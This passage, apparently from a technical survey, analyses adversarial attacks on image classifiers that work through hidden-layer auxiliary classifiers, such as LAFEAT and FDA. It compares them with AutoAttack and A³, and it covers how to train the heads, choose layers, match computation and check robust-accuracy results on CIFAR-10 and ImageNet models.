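LAFEAT's auxiliary classifiers can apparently learn from either the training set or the images under attack. Yu and colleagues used the training set, but they remark that the choice made a negligible difference to the attack's strength, given enough examples. They give no table, so we don't know how large the difference was or how many examples are enough.

They attribute this to both sets coming from the same distribution, but the network's weights were fit to only one of them. Deep features usually separate the training images more cleanly than new images, so an auxiliary classifier trained on those features learns from easier examples than it will meet in the attack. The difference could be small in practice, as Yu and colleagues observed, but it may be larger for a network that has badly overfitted.

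Training the auxiliary classifiers on the attacked images is legitimate for the same reason as using those images to choose the layer. It also helps an evaluator who has a model's weights but not its training data. The evaluator already has the labels, since scoring the attack requires them.

Accuracy can be misleading when the training set is very small. A pooled linear head on 640 channels, with a bias, can fit any labels, even random ones, on up to 641 images, as long as the images' averaged features are not redundant. 100% accuracy from a head trained on 500 attacked images is therefore no evidence that the layer separates the classes. Even with 1,282 images, the head could perfectly separate two randomly assigned groups about half the time.

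CIFAR-10 has 10,000 test images, about 16 times the number of weights per class, and 50,000 training images, about 78 times that number. Both sets are easily large enough for a head this simple, which may be why Yu and colleagues saw so little difference between them. Their remark doesn't show that a few hundred images would be enough to train a head.

With a small training set, it makes sense to add weight decay and hold out some images to check accuracy. The evaluator can then retrain the head on all the images.

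FDA's heads have a harder problem because each has only about 1,300 positive examples and far more parameters. In every FDA experiment, the heads were trained on the same data as the source network. Inkawhich and colleagues tested different data sets, but they also trained a new source network on each one, so these tests do not isolate the effect of the heads' data. A ResNet-50 trained on set A correctly classified 95% of set A's images from the shared classes, but only 81% of set B's. The features themselves carried over imperfectly, so better heads might not have recovered the lost transfer.

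A cleaner test would keep one ImageNet network frozen and train its auxiliary classifiers on 50, 200 or 1,300 images of the target class. The result would matter in practice because an attacker can easily download a trained network but may have to collect the labelled images.

### How much training

Training LAFEAT's linear heads beyond convergence should do little harm, because it mostly enlarges the logits, which the attack's scaling cancels. When the classes are perfectly separable, the direction of the weights can also keep changing, but only slowly.

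The LAFEAT team next studied numerical precision. *LAFIT* (Yu, Gao and Xu, 2024), the journal successor to LAFEAT, still attacks through latent features but adds a loss that normalises the logits, to stop rounding errors from hiding the gradient. *Efficient Loss Function by Minimizing the Detrimental Effect of Floating Point* (Yu and Xu, 2023) identifies relative errors in the gradient, caused by floating-point arithmetic, as a fundamental reason why such attacks fail. Normalisation makes an attack less sensitive to how long its heads were trained, but it cannot correct weights that point in the wrong direction.

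Stopping training too early can weaken the attack without producing an error message, because even a head with random initial weights has a gradient. After one epoch, the head may classify most images correctly but still have poor weights for similar classes, such as cats and dogs. Those weights matter most in an untargeted attack, since the nearest wrong class is often a similar one.

Training FDA's nonlinear heads too much could also be harmful, because they can memorise the few positives. *Query-Free Adversarial Transfer via Undertrained Surrogates* (2020) offers some support for this concern. It compares whole source networks saved at different epochs and reports that adversarial examples transfer best from those that have not finished training. The analogy with heads is loose, since training a whole network also changes its features, which head training leaves fixed. An attacker who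 has a stand-in for the target can save the heads at several points during training and test which ones transfer best to it.

### The closest tests at a fixed layer

*On Improving Adversarial Transferability of Vision Transformers*, by Naseer and colleagues, comes closest to testing how the accuracy of auxiliary classifiers affects attacks. Its refinement modules made predictions from intermediate blocks more accurate, and attacks through the refined tokens also transferred better.

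This fits the idea that better classifiers make better attacks but does not prove it, because the modules also use the patch tokens, which the original class-token predictions at those blocks do not use directly. The modules' gradients therefore reach parts of the features by a new route, which could improve transfer even if accuracy stayed the same. Separating the two explanations would require training modules of the same design to different accuracies.

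*Towards Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Vision Transformers* (2021) criticizes token refinement for needing the ImageNet training set and slow fine-tuning. It also argues that many transformers have too few class tokens for the method.

A better source does not always give a better attack, at least when the source is a whole network. *On the Trade-Off Between Transparency and Security in Adversarial Machine Learning* (2025) ranks 68 defended CIFAR-10 models by their accuracy under AutoAttack, picks one at random from each tenth of the ranking, and uses each as the source for nine attacks on the others. The correlations between the source's robustness and the attacks' success all lay between −0.5 and 0.5, and the paper concludes that robustness was not a significant factor.

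With ten source models, though, a correlation has to exceed about 0.63 in absolute value to be significant at the 5% level, so the experiment could easily have missed a moderate relationship. It also concerns the robustness of whole models rather than the clean accuracy of heads, so it is little evidence of how long to train a head.

### The missing experiment

To test directly how much a head's accuracy matters, an evaluator would fix the network, layer and head design, and vary only the head's training. LAFEAT on CIFAR-10 is a good starting point because its heads take little computation. Comparing the following heads would distinguish the main possibilities.

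| Head | What it would reveal |
|---|---|
| Random weights, no training | Whether training matters at all |
| Full training on shuffled labels | Whether the labels matter, beyond the size of the weights |
| 650, 2,500, 10,000 and 50,000 images | How much data the attack needs |
| 1, 10 and 100 epochs | How much training the attack needs |
| Full training, then altered biases | Whether accuracy matters when the weights stay the same |

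Each head would attack the same images with the same $\beta$, starting noise and number of iterations. The evaluator would record each head's held-out accuracy and how often the head was active, and include an output-only attack for comparison. Tuning $\beta$ separately for each head would hide some of the damage a bad head does, because tuning could set $\beta=0$, which removes the head from the attack. A second test with tuning would still be worth running, since it is closer to how people use the attack.

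Attacks using different heads would probably give the same result on most images, so comparing two attacks depends on the images where only one succeeds. If there are 25 such images in a test set of 1,000, a split of 18 to 7 is about the smallest that chance would not easily explain. That split is a difference of 1.1 percentage points in robust accuracy. Repeating each condition with several training seeds would show how much of a difference comes from the particular head rather than the condition.

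Running the ten conditions in the table and the output-only attack on 1,000 images for 100 iterations would take at most 1.1 million forward and backward passes, about as much computation as 22 epochs of ordinary training on CIFAR-10. A small laboratory could easily run the experiment, at least for one model.

A test of how much training the auxiliary heads need should include a defence with a misleading output gradient as well as one without. When a model's output gradient already gives a good attack direction, a useless head might do little harm, so testing only on such models could lead to the wrong conclusion that heads need hardly any training.

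### Why comparing layers does not answer the question

Heads on deeper layers are usually more accurate, so it is tempting to compare layers and treat the result as evidence about accuracy. But depth changes several other things that affect an attack:

- Fewer layers remain that could correct or discard the change.
- The features become more specific to the source network, which can hurt transfer.
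- The grid of positions shrinks and the number of channels changes.
- The same head design may suit one layer and be too simple for another.

FDA's results show that more accurate layers are not always better. Targeted success rose with depth, peaked in the later middle part of the network and then fell. The heads beyond the peak agreed more closely with the output of an accurate network, so they were presumably more accurate than the heads before the peak. All of these attacks ran for ten iterations, and a longer attack might have a different peak.

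Low accuracy at an early layer may mean that the layer contains little information about the class, or that the head cannot use the information in the form it takes there. For instance, a pooled linear head discards all spatial arrangement, so it might do badly on a layer where a convolutional head does well.

An evaluator can separate the effect of accuracy from that of depth by deliberately making the deeper head less accurate. For example, if the head on an early layer reaches 60% accuracy and the one on a late layer reaches 85%, the evaluator can train the late head on fewer images so that it also reaches only 60%. Any remaining difference between the attacks would then have to come from something other than clean accuracy. Changing the late head's biases instead would not work, because this can lower accuracy without changing the weights that guide the attack.

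Fooling an accurate auxiliary classifier may not change the network's output. *Ensemble everything everywhere* (2024) describes an experiment with linear classifiers on the intermediate layers of a ResNet-152 that was pretrained on ImageNet and adapted to CIFAR-10. Attacks on early or middle layers mainly changed predictions in the same part of the network. The perturbation budget was 8/255, as in LAFEAT's experiments.

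LAFEAT's results seem to contradict this, since attacks on an early block often fooled the final output. The choice of models may explain the difference, because Yu and colleagues attacked published defences with known weaknesses, while the ResNet-152 was an ordinary pretrained network.

The design of the head may affect which layer works best. With fully connected heads, Inkawhich and colleagues found that the best DenseNet-121 layer was at the end of the third dense block, which has 24 layers, but they had not tested the block's 18th layer. When they later used convolutional heads, they tested both the 18th layer and the end of the block, and the 18th layer worked best.

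Better heads might have made the earlier layer more useful. The later search used only 200 images, so the change could also be noise, and the best ResNet-50 layer stayed the same. Anyone who changes the head design should at least test the neighbouring layers again.

### Agreement with the network's output

Inkawhich and colleagues measured how far the heads' predictions differed from the source network's at each layer. For every image, they collected the logits of the ten class heads in one vector and the network's logits for the same ten classes in another. They applied softmax to each and calculated the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how much one probability distribution differs from another:

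$$D_l(x)=\sum_{c}q_{l,c}(x)\log\frac{q_{l,c}(x)}{p_c(x)}$$

Here $q_{l,c}$ is the probability from the heads at layer $l$ and $p_c$ is the probability from the network. A divergence of zero means the two distributions are identical. The team averaged the divergence over 500 images and treated low divergence as high agreement.

In all three source networks, agreement was low in layers near the input and high in layers near the output. The layer that gave the best transfer came just before agreement began to rise sharply. Inkawhich and colleagues interpreted this as the point where features change from being general to the task to being specific to the network. Heads after that point would then make the attack overfit to the source network.

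Maps of the image regions that most influenced each head fit this explanation. In the DenseNet, these regions were broad at early layers. At the layers that transferred well, they had narrowed to specific parts of the object that also mattered to the final classifier. The maps cover only a small number of example images, so they are more an illustration of the idea than a test of it.

The divergence measures both disagreement about classes and differences in confidence. Suppose the network's logits for three classes are (4, 2, 0). A head with logits (2, 1, 0) ranks the classes in the same order but has a divergence of 0.16. A head with logits (4, 0, 2) puts the wrong class in second place, yet its divergence is only slightly higher, at 0.20.

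An undertrained head often has small logits, so it can seem to disagree with the network when it is only less confident. Before comparing layers, an evaluator could rescale each head's logits to match the network's as closely as possible on held-out images. Counting how often the head and the network choose the same class is a cruder measure, but scaling all of a head's logits equally does not change it.

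The pattern also doesn't show that low agreement causes good transfer. Agreement rises with depth in any trained network, since the last heads receive nearly the same features as the output layer. The explanation is plausible because three networks have a peak near the bend in the curve, but other properties that change with depth could produce the same pattern.

Low agreement also has a drawback, which Inkawhich and colleagues gave as their reason for adding the output loss to their later attack. The DenseNet-121 results show that a deep head can provide much of the same benefit as the output loss. The figures below are targeted success rates against ResNet-50, in per cent.

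| Layers with heads | Without output loss | With output loss |
|---|---|---|
| One | 20.4 | 37.4 |
| Two | 22.3 | 40.5 |
| Three | 22.2 | 41.7 |
| Four | 43.7 | 49.4 |
| Five | 44.4 | 50.1 |

The fourth layer is in the middle of the last dense block, past the point where agreement rises sharply. Adding it to the three-layer attack raised the success rate from 22.2% to 43.7%. Adding the output loss instead raised it to 41.7%. Adding both raised it to 49.4%, a much smaller gain than the two separate gains combined.

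This suggests that the deep head and the output loss supply similar information. A head that agrees closely with the output is a poor choice as the only layer in a transfer attack, but it can help changes in the middle of the network reach the prediction. The output loss does the same without any training.

White-box attacks have no separate target model, so overfitting to the source is not a problem. A head that exactly copied the output would not harm LAFEAT, but it would add nothing. When the output's gradient is faulty, a head is useful because it disagrees somewhat with the output. Yu and colleagues do not report how closely the heads agree with the output at each block, so it is unclear whether FDA's pattern would help to choose LAFEAT's layer.

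### Class separability in perturbation steps

Inkawhich and colleagues measured how far an image must move before a head assigns it to another class, which clean accuracy does not measure. They ran FDA with a very small step, for example 0.00005, until the chosen head's confidence passed a threshold such as 99.9%, and used the number of steps as the distance.

They did this for the image's own class and for other classes. Separability was the average number of steps to another class minus the average number to the image's own:

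$$S_l=\overline{T}_l(\text{other class})-\overline{T}_l(\text{own class})$$

Suppose an image needs 40 steps to be classified very confidently as "goose" and 240 as "hippo". At 0.00005 per step, the extra 200 steps change any pixel by at most 0.01, or about 2.5 levels on the usual scale from 0 to 255. The full FDA budget of 16/255 would allow about 1,255 such steps in one direction.

The classes were somewhat separable at every layer, even close to the image, so an auxiliary classifier that beats chance is not enough to show that a layer is good to attack. DenseNet-121 generally had the most separable features and VGG19 had by far the least, which matches how well they worked as source models. Inkawhich and colleagues suggest that when classes are well separated, moving toward one of them is less likely to lead into a region shared with others.

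The measurement depends on the head as well as the features. A confidence of 99.9% requires a logit of 6.9. If further training doubled all the logits, an image would need an original logit of only 3.45 to reach that threshold, so it would get there in fewer steps. Subtracting the distance to the image's own class removes only part of this effect. Comparisons are fairer when the heads have had the same training and are equally well calibrated.

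The number of steps also depends on how strongly the pixels affect the features. If small pixel changes alter a layer's features a lot, its classes can seem poorly separated even when they are far apart in feature space. This dependence makes the measure relevant to attacks, but it also means the measure doesn't reflect class separation alone.

Three networks are too few to show that separability predicts transfer, since two unrelated rankings of three items match by chance one time in six. VGG19's perturbations also raised the target-class probability in other networks' layers by at most about 40 percentage points, while those from the other two networks raised it by up to about 80. This smaller effect may be a consequence of poor separability or a separate reason for VGG19's poor results.

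### Disruption without a classifier

For untargeted transfer, it is not clear that the attack needs a trained head at all. Inkawhich and colleagues compared three ways of pushing an image away from its original class at a chosen layer:

- Lower the head's probability for the original class.
- Lower that probability and also move the features as far as possible from where they started.
- Move the features as far as possible, with no head.

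The attacks were computed on DenseNet-121 and ResNet-50 and tested on VGG19, with perturbation budgets of 4/255 and 8/255. Combining head and feature disruption generally worked best. At the best layers, it produced an average error rate of 37% with the smaller budget and 79% with the larger one, which were 9 and 27 percentage points higher than the best output attack achieved.

Disruption alone generally came second, though it was slightly the best of the three with DenseNet-121 as the source. Lowering the head's probability alone did worst, often worse than the momentum attack at the output. For causing any error, moving the features far mattered more than knowing which direction led out of the class.

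A likely reason is that the head's objective is too easy to satisfy. Once the head gives the original class a probability near zero, it adds little more to the attack, even if the features have moved only just far enough and the target model may still recognise the image. The disruption objective keeps pushing the features further, limited only by the pixel budget.

The result does not carry over to targeted attacks, because distance alone cannot select a class. The Activation Attack is a better control for these. Like FDA, it moves features toward a class, but it doesn't use a trained head. In the ten-class experiment, every version of FDA had a much higher targeted success rate than the Activation Attack. Plain FDA routinely caused fewer errors overall than the Activation Attack, so the trained head's advantage was in reaching the chosen class.

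An evaluator running an untargeted transfer attack should therefore try disruption before training any auxiliary classifiers. Disruption needs a random starting point to have a useful gradient. LAFEAT lacks a comparable control. Replacing its trained head with a random or disruption-only objective would show how much the learned class information contributes in the white-box case.

### Signs of a poor head or layer

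There is no known minimum accuracy that a head needs to be useful. The following signs are more informative than a single cutoff, and most take little computation to check.

If held-out accuracy is still rising, the head needs more training. If training accuracy is high but held-out accuracy has stopped improving or begun to fall, the head needs more images or stronger regularisation. For a binary FDA head, overall accuracy can mislead because negatives are so common. A better check is how often the head scores a random positive above a random negative, which does not depend on the head's bias term.

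One way to check an auxiliary classifier is to train it twice with different seeds and compare the signs of the image gradients. Unrelated gradients agree on about half the pixels. Two converged linear classifiers trained with the same data and weight decay should agree on nearly all of them, so agreement near half suggests that training has barely begun or that the code has a bug. Nonlinear classifiers can differ more without being bad, so comparing their attacks is safer than setting a fixed threshold.

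If a larger head is much more accurate, the original head was probably too simple for the layer. For example, if a pooled linear head reaches 30% accuracy and a convolutional one reaches 70%, the layer is informative. If both remain near chance after proper training, the computation is better spent on a different layer.

If the attack cannot fool the head, this suggests a problem that arises before the later layers are involved. The gradient may be saturated or blocked, or the network may be in a different batch normalisation mode from the one used to train the head. The layer could also be robust within the budget, but the evaluator should test the code with a larger budget before concluding this.

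If the attack fools the auxiliary classifier but not the network, either the later layers are correcting the change or the classifier relies on information that those layers ignore. Training the same classifier for longer will probably not help much. Adding the output loss or moving to a deeper layer is more promising.

Running a trained head and a random one through the same attack on a few hundred images shows whether the training helps. If their success rates are close, the learned classes are contributing little, and the gain over an output attack may come from disturbing the features or from an extra attempt. In LAFEAT, a search that keeps choosing $\beta=0$ is a similar warning, provided that each value of $\beta$ gets a full run on the same images. The usual search stops at the first success, so its count of winning values mainly reflects the order in which it tried them.

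## Judging whether the attack worked

An attack run ends with a set of altered images and a robust accuracy, and that figure can be wrong in either direction. Images that exceed the perturbation budget make the model look too weak, while a stalled gradient makes it look too strong. An evaluator should therefore make five checks, in this order:

1. Classify the finished images with the original model.
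2. Confirm the perturbation budget and the pixel range.
3. Attack only the images that the model first classified correctly.
4. Match the computation across the attacks being compared.
5. Keep the strongest result for each image.

### From finished images to robust accuracy

For the first check, the evaluator should load a fresh copy of the model from its published weights, in case training the auxiliary classifiers changed the working copy. In a transfer attack, the model to load is the target model.

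The second check compares every finished image with its original. No pixel may differ by more than ε, all values must lie between 0 and 1, and none may be undefined. An undefined pixel usually produces undefined logits, and code that doesn't check for them will count the meaningless prediction as a success. *RobustBench*, by Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, gives a sample run that reports all three figures: a largest change of 0.03137 (8/255), a range of 0 to 1 and no undefined values.

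Small differences in the budget can matter. Some defenses, including TRADES, use an ε of 0.031 instead of 8/255. The two values are nearly equal in floating point, but 0.031 is only 7.9 steps on the usual 0–255 scale. An attack saved as an ordinary image file can therefore change each pixel by at most 7 steps instead of 8.

The sample run also shows how to do the third check. The model classified 46 of 50 images correctly. APGD on cross-entropy broke 19 of these, and APGD on the DLR loss broke one more, which left 26 correct. Robust accuracy is therefore 26 out of 50, or 52%. The attack's success rate is 20 out of 46, or 43%, because it excludes the four images the model misclassified before the attack. The two percentages do not add up to 100 because they have different denominators. For a targeted attack, the evaluator should also leave out images that the target model already assigned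 to the chosen class.

The number of test images limits how small a difference a comparison can detect. *Reducing information dependency does not cause training data privacy* runs AutoAttack on 1,024 images, so each image changes the measured accuracy by about 0.1 percentage points, and the standard error near 50% accuracy is about 1.6 points. This sample is large enough to distinguish a robust model from a weak one but too small to rank two strong attacks.

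None of this reveals whether an attack has stalled. *Improving Adversarial Robustness via Activation Amplification and Attenuation* (2026) checks that robust accuracy falls as iterations increase and that white-box attacks beat the black-box Square Attack. *Auto-ART* (2026), a framework for automated robustness testing, screens models for such problems before the main evaluation. Its settings include a threshold of 0.15 for the discrepancy between white-box and black-box results. A failed test is a good reason to try an auxiliary classifier, since faulty output gradients are the problem it is best suited to avoid.

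### Matching the computation

Any attack improves with more attempts, so a comparison means little unless the attacks use similar amounts of computation. AttackBench, the benchmark described in *Evaluating the Evaluators* (2025), limits every attack to the same total number of forward and backward passes. It scores each attack by how close it comes to the best combined result of all the tested attacks.

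Yu and colleagues count only forward passes. On CIFAR-10, their standard version of LAFEAT takes at most 6,000 per image, compared with 8,300 for AutoAttack, so they conclude that LAFEAT has the better worst case. But each LAFEAT iteration also needs a backward pass, whereas 5,000 of AutoAttack's forward passes come from Square Attack, which computes no gradients. AutoAttack's other three attacks take about 1,900 gradient steps in total. With backward passes included, the maximum is 12,000 passes for LAFEAT and about 10,200 for AutoAttack, which gives AutoAttack the better worst case.

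The totals for a whole test set show the same thing. *Practical Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness via Adaptive Auto Attack* (Liu, Cheng and colleagues, 2022) counts the passes that AutoAttack and the paper's own attack, A³, used on the 10,000 CIFAR-10 test images. The LAFEAT row below is a lower bound based on the 5,298 images that survived all 6,000 iterations on TRADES.

| Attack on TRADES | Forward passes (millions) | Backward passes (millions) | Robust accuracy (%) |
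|---|---|---|---|
| AutoAttack | 42.0 | 10.4 | 53.08 |
| LAFEAT | at least 31.8 | at least 31.8 | 52.98 |
| A³ | 3.6 | 1.8 | 53.01 |

LAFEAT's row doesn't include the computation needed to prepare the attack. Training the heads takes up to 5 million forward passes. If the evaluator searches all 15 residual blocks, that adds roughly 16 to 25 million forward and backward passes.

### Why tuning on the test images is allowed

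An evaluator may choose $\beta$ on the test images for the same reason as the layer: any success within the budget proves that an adversarial example exists. To put this as a formula, let $r(x)$ be 1 if no adversarial example exists for image $x$ within the budget, and 0 otherwise. Let $a_s(x)$ be 1 if the model still classifies $x$ correctly after an attack with settings $s$. For any set of settings $S$,

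$$r(x)\;\le\;\min_{s\in S}a_s(x)$$

Averaging over the images gives an upper bound on robust accuracy, and more tuning can only bring that bound closer to the true value.

Every setting tried, including those that failed, should count toward an attack's total compute. Each setting is another attempt and, by the same formula, adding attempts can lower the minimum but never raise it. If LAFEAT tries six values of $\beta$, a competing attack should get six restarts to make the comparison fair.

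This argument only partly applies to transfer attacks. A misclassified image still proves that the target has an adversarial example. But an evaluator who picks the layer by checking the target's outputs has queried the target, so the resulting success rate no longer measures an attack on an unseen model.

Taking the minimum is also the fifth check. If two attacks each leave 53% of the images correctly classified but fail on different images, together they leave fewer than 53%. Yu and colleagues compare LAFEAT's total with AutoAttack's but do not report the result of combining them. The combined result would have shown how many images LAFEAT breaks that AutoAttack does not, which an evaluator who already runs AutoAttack needs to know.

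### LAFEAT's 2021 benchmark

LAFEAT's main test covered 20 defended models on CIFAR-10 and four on CIFAR-100. Yu and colleagues took AutoAttack's results from its public list as of November 2020. The table gives robust accuracies in per cent on 12 of the 24 models, for the version of LAFEAT with 100 iterations, six values of $\beta$ and multiple targets.

| CIFAR-10 defence | Reported by its developers | AutoAttack | LAFEAT | LAFEAT's gain |
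|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial weight perturbation | 60.04 | 60.04 | 59.97 | 0.07 |
| Training with unlabelled data | 62.50 | 59.53 | 59.42 | 0.11 |
| Misclassification-aware training | 65.04 | 56.29 | 56.13 | 0.16 |
| TRADES | 56.43 | 53.08 | 52.98 | 0.10 |
| Fast adversarial training | 46.44 | 43.41 | 43.29 | 0.12 |
| Neural Level Sets | 79.67 | 40.22 | 39.81 | 0.41 |
| Feature Scattering | 60.60 | 36.64 | 36.02 | 0.62 |
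| Adversarial Interpolation | 68.70 | 36.45 | 35.24 | 1.21 |
| Sensible Adversarial Learning | 57.23 | 34.22 | 33.39 | 0.83 |
| Stylized Adversarial Defense | 78.68 | 13.42 | 11.16 | 2.26 |
| Manifold Regularization | 77.68 | 1.35 | 0.22 | 1.13 |
| Prototype Conformity Loss | 32.32 | 0.28 | 0.06 | 0.22 |

LAFEAT did better than AutoAttack on all 24 models. On 16, mostly conventional adversarially trained networks, the gain was between 0.06 and 0.17 percentage points, or 6 to 17 images out of 10,000. On the other eight, it ranged from 0.22 to 2.26 points. Seven of these are the specialised defences on which Yu and colleagues had first tried attacking through hidden layers. The eighth uses MMA training, which is meant to move the decision boundary away from each training image.

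The paper makes the attack look more decisive than it was by highlighting the difference between LAFEAT's results and those the defences' developers had reported. For Manifold Regularization that difference is 77.47 points, but AutoAttack had already accounted for 76.33 of them. LAFEAT broke a further 113 of the 135 images that had survived AutoAttack.

A gain of 0.1 points is also small compared with other differences between evaluations. AutoAttack's result for one adversarially trained ResNet-50 is 49.21% in LAFEAT's table and 49.25% in Croce and colleagues' current list, a difference of four images. The reduced version of AutoAttack in *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* raised accuracies by about 0.5 points, several times LAFEAT's usual gain. Someone who ran that version and then added LAFEAT could easily attribute successes to the hidden layers that the full AutoAttack would have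 achieved without them.

Running LAFEAT for longer hardly helped. Using 1,000 iterations and ten values of $\beta$ raised the limit from 6,000 passes to 100,000, but robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 fell by at most another 0.10 points. On TRADES, it fell from 52.98% to 52.94%. The experiment doesn't show whether few adversarial examples remained or this kind of search could not find them.

### How much the head contributes

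Besides using a head, LAFEAT differs from plain PGD in its loss, step sizes and choice of targets. To test how much each of these four tactics contributes, Yu and colleagues ran all 16 combinations on 14 CIFAR-10 defences. The table gives the number of defences on which each combination beat AutoAttack.

| Other tactics in use | Without a head | With a head and a search over β |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 4 |
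| Surrogate loss | 0 | 4 |
| Decreasing step size | 1 | 5 |
| Multiple targets | 2 | 7 |
| Loss and step size | 5 | 8 |
| Loss and targets | 2 | 7 |
| Step size and targets | 3 | 7 |
| All three | 9 | 14 |

Adding the head let the attack beat AutoAttack on three to five more defences in every row, so it helped whatever other components the attack used. Without the head, the attack still beat AutoAttack on nine of the 14 defences, five fewer than the full version. Removing the multiple targets instead reduced the wins by six, and removing either the loss or the step-size schedule reduced them by seven, so by this count the head made the smallest difference of the four.

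Yu and colleagues also measured the average drop in accuracy, and by that measure the latent features always made the largest difference. The two findings are compatible because a tally of wins counts a win by 0.01 points the same as a win by two points, whereas a few defences that nearly defeat an output-only attack can dominate an average.

The surrogate loss gained between three and seven defences, but only when the step size also decreased. The loss may give a better direction that a constant step is too coarse to exploit near the end of the attack. An evaluator who copies the loss into an ordinary PGD loop should not expect LAFEAT's results.

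The ablation never tested the head without the search over $\beta$, so the attack with a head had several attempts per loss. Some of its advantage may come from these extra attempts. A better control would restart the output-only attack from a new random point each time the other attack changed $\beta$.

A smaller experiment puts a number on the head's contribution for a conventional model. Yu and colleagues trained a wide residual network on adversarial examples in the usual way, then attacked it with and without latent features:

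- PGD with 100 iterations left 47.06% robust accuracy.
- LAFEAT without latent features left 41.21%.
- LAFEAT with latent features left 41.05%.

Of the 6.01 points between PGD and the full attack, 5.85 came from the other tactics and 0.16 from the head. This result covers only one model, but it agrees with the benchmark. On an ordinary adversarially trained network, most of LAFEAT's advantage over PGD comes from improvements that need no auxiliary classifier. The head probably matters more on the specialised defences, but there is no equivalent measurement for them.

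### Speed of convergence

Yu and colleagues also argue that latent features make an attack faster. They compared untargeted LAFEAT, run for 100 iterations at each of ten values of $\beta$, with APGD on the DLR loss, run for ten restarts of 100 iterations each. Both attacks could use up to 1,000 iterations. The researchers noted how soon LAFEAT overtook APGD's final result.

| Defence | Iterations LAFEAT needed |
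|---|---|
| Training with unlabelled data | 25 |
| TRADES | 15 |
| Neural Level Sets | 4 |
| Prototype Conformity Loss | 160 |

LAFEAT's speed-up is smaller than the 6 to 250 times obtained by dividing 1,000 by these figures. APGD may have come within a few images of its final result during the first restart and spent the other 900 iterations on those last few. The count also excludes the evaluator's work in training the heads and choosing the layer.

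LAFEAT also used a different loss and step schedule, so the test doesn't isolate the effect of latent features. Untargeted APGD on the DLR loss is also a fairly weak baseline, since the targeted version in AutoAttack breaks more images. LAFEAT probably finds the easy adversarial examples within a few dozen iterations. This saves little computation in a leaderboard-style evaluation, because most of it goes into the images that never break.

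### Pruned models

Pruning sets many of a network's weights to zero to reduce memory use and computation. HYDRA is a pruning method that considers robustness when choosing which weights to remove. Its original evaluation used PGD with 50 iterations and ten restarts. Yu and colleagues attacked four HYDRA models with LAFEAT.

| Weights removed | Robust accuracy, LAFEAT (%) | Robust accuracy, PGD (%) | Difference (points) | Difference as a share of the PGD figure | Clean accuracy (%) |
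|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 53.94 | 57.2 | 3.26 | 5.7% | 85.6 |
| 90% | 51.68 | 55.2 | 3.52 | 6.4% | 83.7 |
| 95% | 49.87 | 54.2 | 4.33 | 8.0% | 82.7 |
| 99% | 42.73 | 47.3 | 4.57 | 9.7% | 75.6 |

The difference grows as the network shrinks, both in points and as a share of the PGD figure. Yu and colleagues infer that attacks that treat the model as a single unit can overestimate the robustness of compressed networks. The data support caution about using PGD on such networks, but they don't show that hidden layers are the cause, because the comparison includes neither LAFEAT without a head nor AutoAttack. A better output loss might have revealed the same differences.

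### Adaptive Auto Attack

Within a year, Adaptive Auto Attack (A³) by Liu and colleagues matched LAFEAT's results on most of its benchmark without training anything. A³ uses only the network's output and makes two changes to how PGD allocates its iterations.

A³ chooses a starting point before each attack by drawing a direction $w$, with one number per class, and taking seven steps that increase $w\cdot f(\hat x)$. These steps move the image to a point where the logits differ from the original ones. The first round uses random directions, and A³ biases later rounds toward directions that led to successes.

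On most models, the useful directions lowered the true class's logit and raised the wrong class's logit, as expected. On some, the successful attacks began by raising the true class's logit. Liu and colleagues suspect that these models' defences mask the gradients.

The second change is to abandon the hardest images. Before each restart, A³ ranks the surviving images by margin and drops those furthest from being misclassified. The share it drops rises by ten percentage points per restart up to 90%, then more slowly to 97%. It attacks the remaining images for longer, going from 25 iterations to 50. Every abandoned image counts as robust, so the upper bound still holds.

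An experiment with reversed directions shows that the starting point matters most on unusual defences. With the same number of iterations, Adversarial Interpolation's robust accuracy was 40.01% with the learned directions, 42.52% with random ones and 55.47% with the learned directions reversed. HYDRA's was 57.26%, 57.36% and 57.47%, respectively.

A³ lowered robust accuracy more than AutoAttack did on all 47 CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 models, by 0.1 points on average. It used about a tenth as many forward passes and a fifth as many backward passes. It also won a 2021 competition for white-box attacks, against 1,680 other teams.

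Sixteen of the CIFAR-10 models also appear in LAFEAT's benchmark. On 12 of them, the two attacks' results are within 0.07 points of each other, and A³ is slightly ahead on three. Better use of the output gradient finds about as many extra adversarial examples with a fraction of the computation, so the usual gain of 0.1 points over AutoAttack is not evidence that hidden layers contain something the output lacks.

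LAFEAT keeps a clear lead on the other four:

| Defence | AutoAttack (%) | A³ (%) | LAFEAT (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feature Scattering | 36.62 | 36.31 | 36.02 |
| Adversarial Interpolation | 36.45 | 36.21 | 35.24 |
| Sensible Adversarial Learning | 34.22 | 34.00 | 33.39 |
| Manifold Regularization | 1.35 | 0.89 | 0.22 |

These results are the strongest evidence that the head helps, but LAFEAT also used more computation. On Adversarial Interpolation, LAFEAT needed at least 42 million passes, compared with about 17 million for A³. Running A³ with the same number of passes would show whether the head or the extra search made the difference.

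Liu and colleagues call LAFEAT impractical because it needs new auxiliary heads for each defence and a training set that the evaluator may not have. The first objection is weak for CIFAR-10, where training the heads takes less than a tenth as many passes as the attack. The training set isn't essential either, because the heads can learn from the test images if there are enough of them. But an attack that needs neither is still more convenient, and on ordinary models it is almost as effective.

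### Newer losses and ensembles

Most later work on white-box evaluation still computes the loss from the network's output but changes the loss function. *MOS-Attack* (2025) optimises several surrogate losses together, eight in its largest version, using a small set of adversarial examples for each image. AutoAttack also uses different losses, but applies them in turn rather than in a single optimisation.

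Al-Najjar and Jelasity's attack, presented in April 2026 in *Breaking the Trade-off between Performance and Cost with an Improved Untargeted APGD*, starts with cross-entropy loss, which gives a strong initial gradient, and then switches to the DLR loss. A refined version also spends its first few steps on a targeted form of the DLR loss, until the classes it selects stop changing. The table shows results for a CIFAR-10 wide residual network with 92.44% clean accuracy.

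| Attack | Robust accuracy (%) | Time (seconds) |
|---|---|---|
| APGD, cross-entropy | 70.28 | 272 |
| APGD, DLR | 68.23 | 276 |
| Cross-entropy, then DLR | 67.67 | 276 |
| Refined version | 67.44 | 275 |
| DLR, then cross-entropy | 69.55 | 274 |
| Targeted APGD | 67.29 | 1,938 |

The refined version comes within 0.15 points of the targeted attack in a seventh of the time, but adding it to the targeted attack lowers robust accuracy only from 67.29% to 67.25%. Once an evaluation includes a strong targeted attack, most additions lower robust accuracy on ordinary models by only a few hundredths of a point, regardless of how they work. Yu and colleagues faced the same difficulty because their baseline was AutoAttack.

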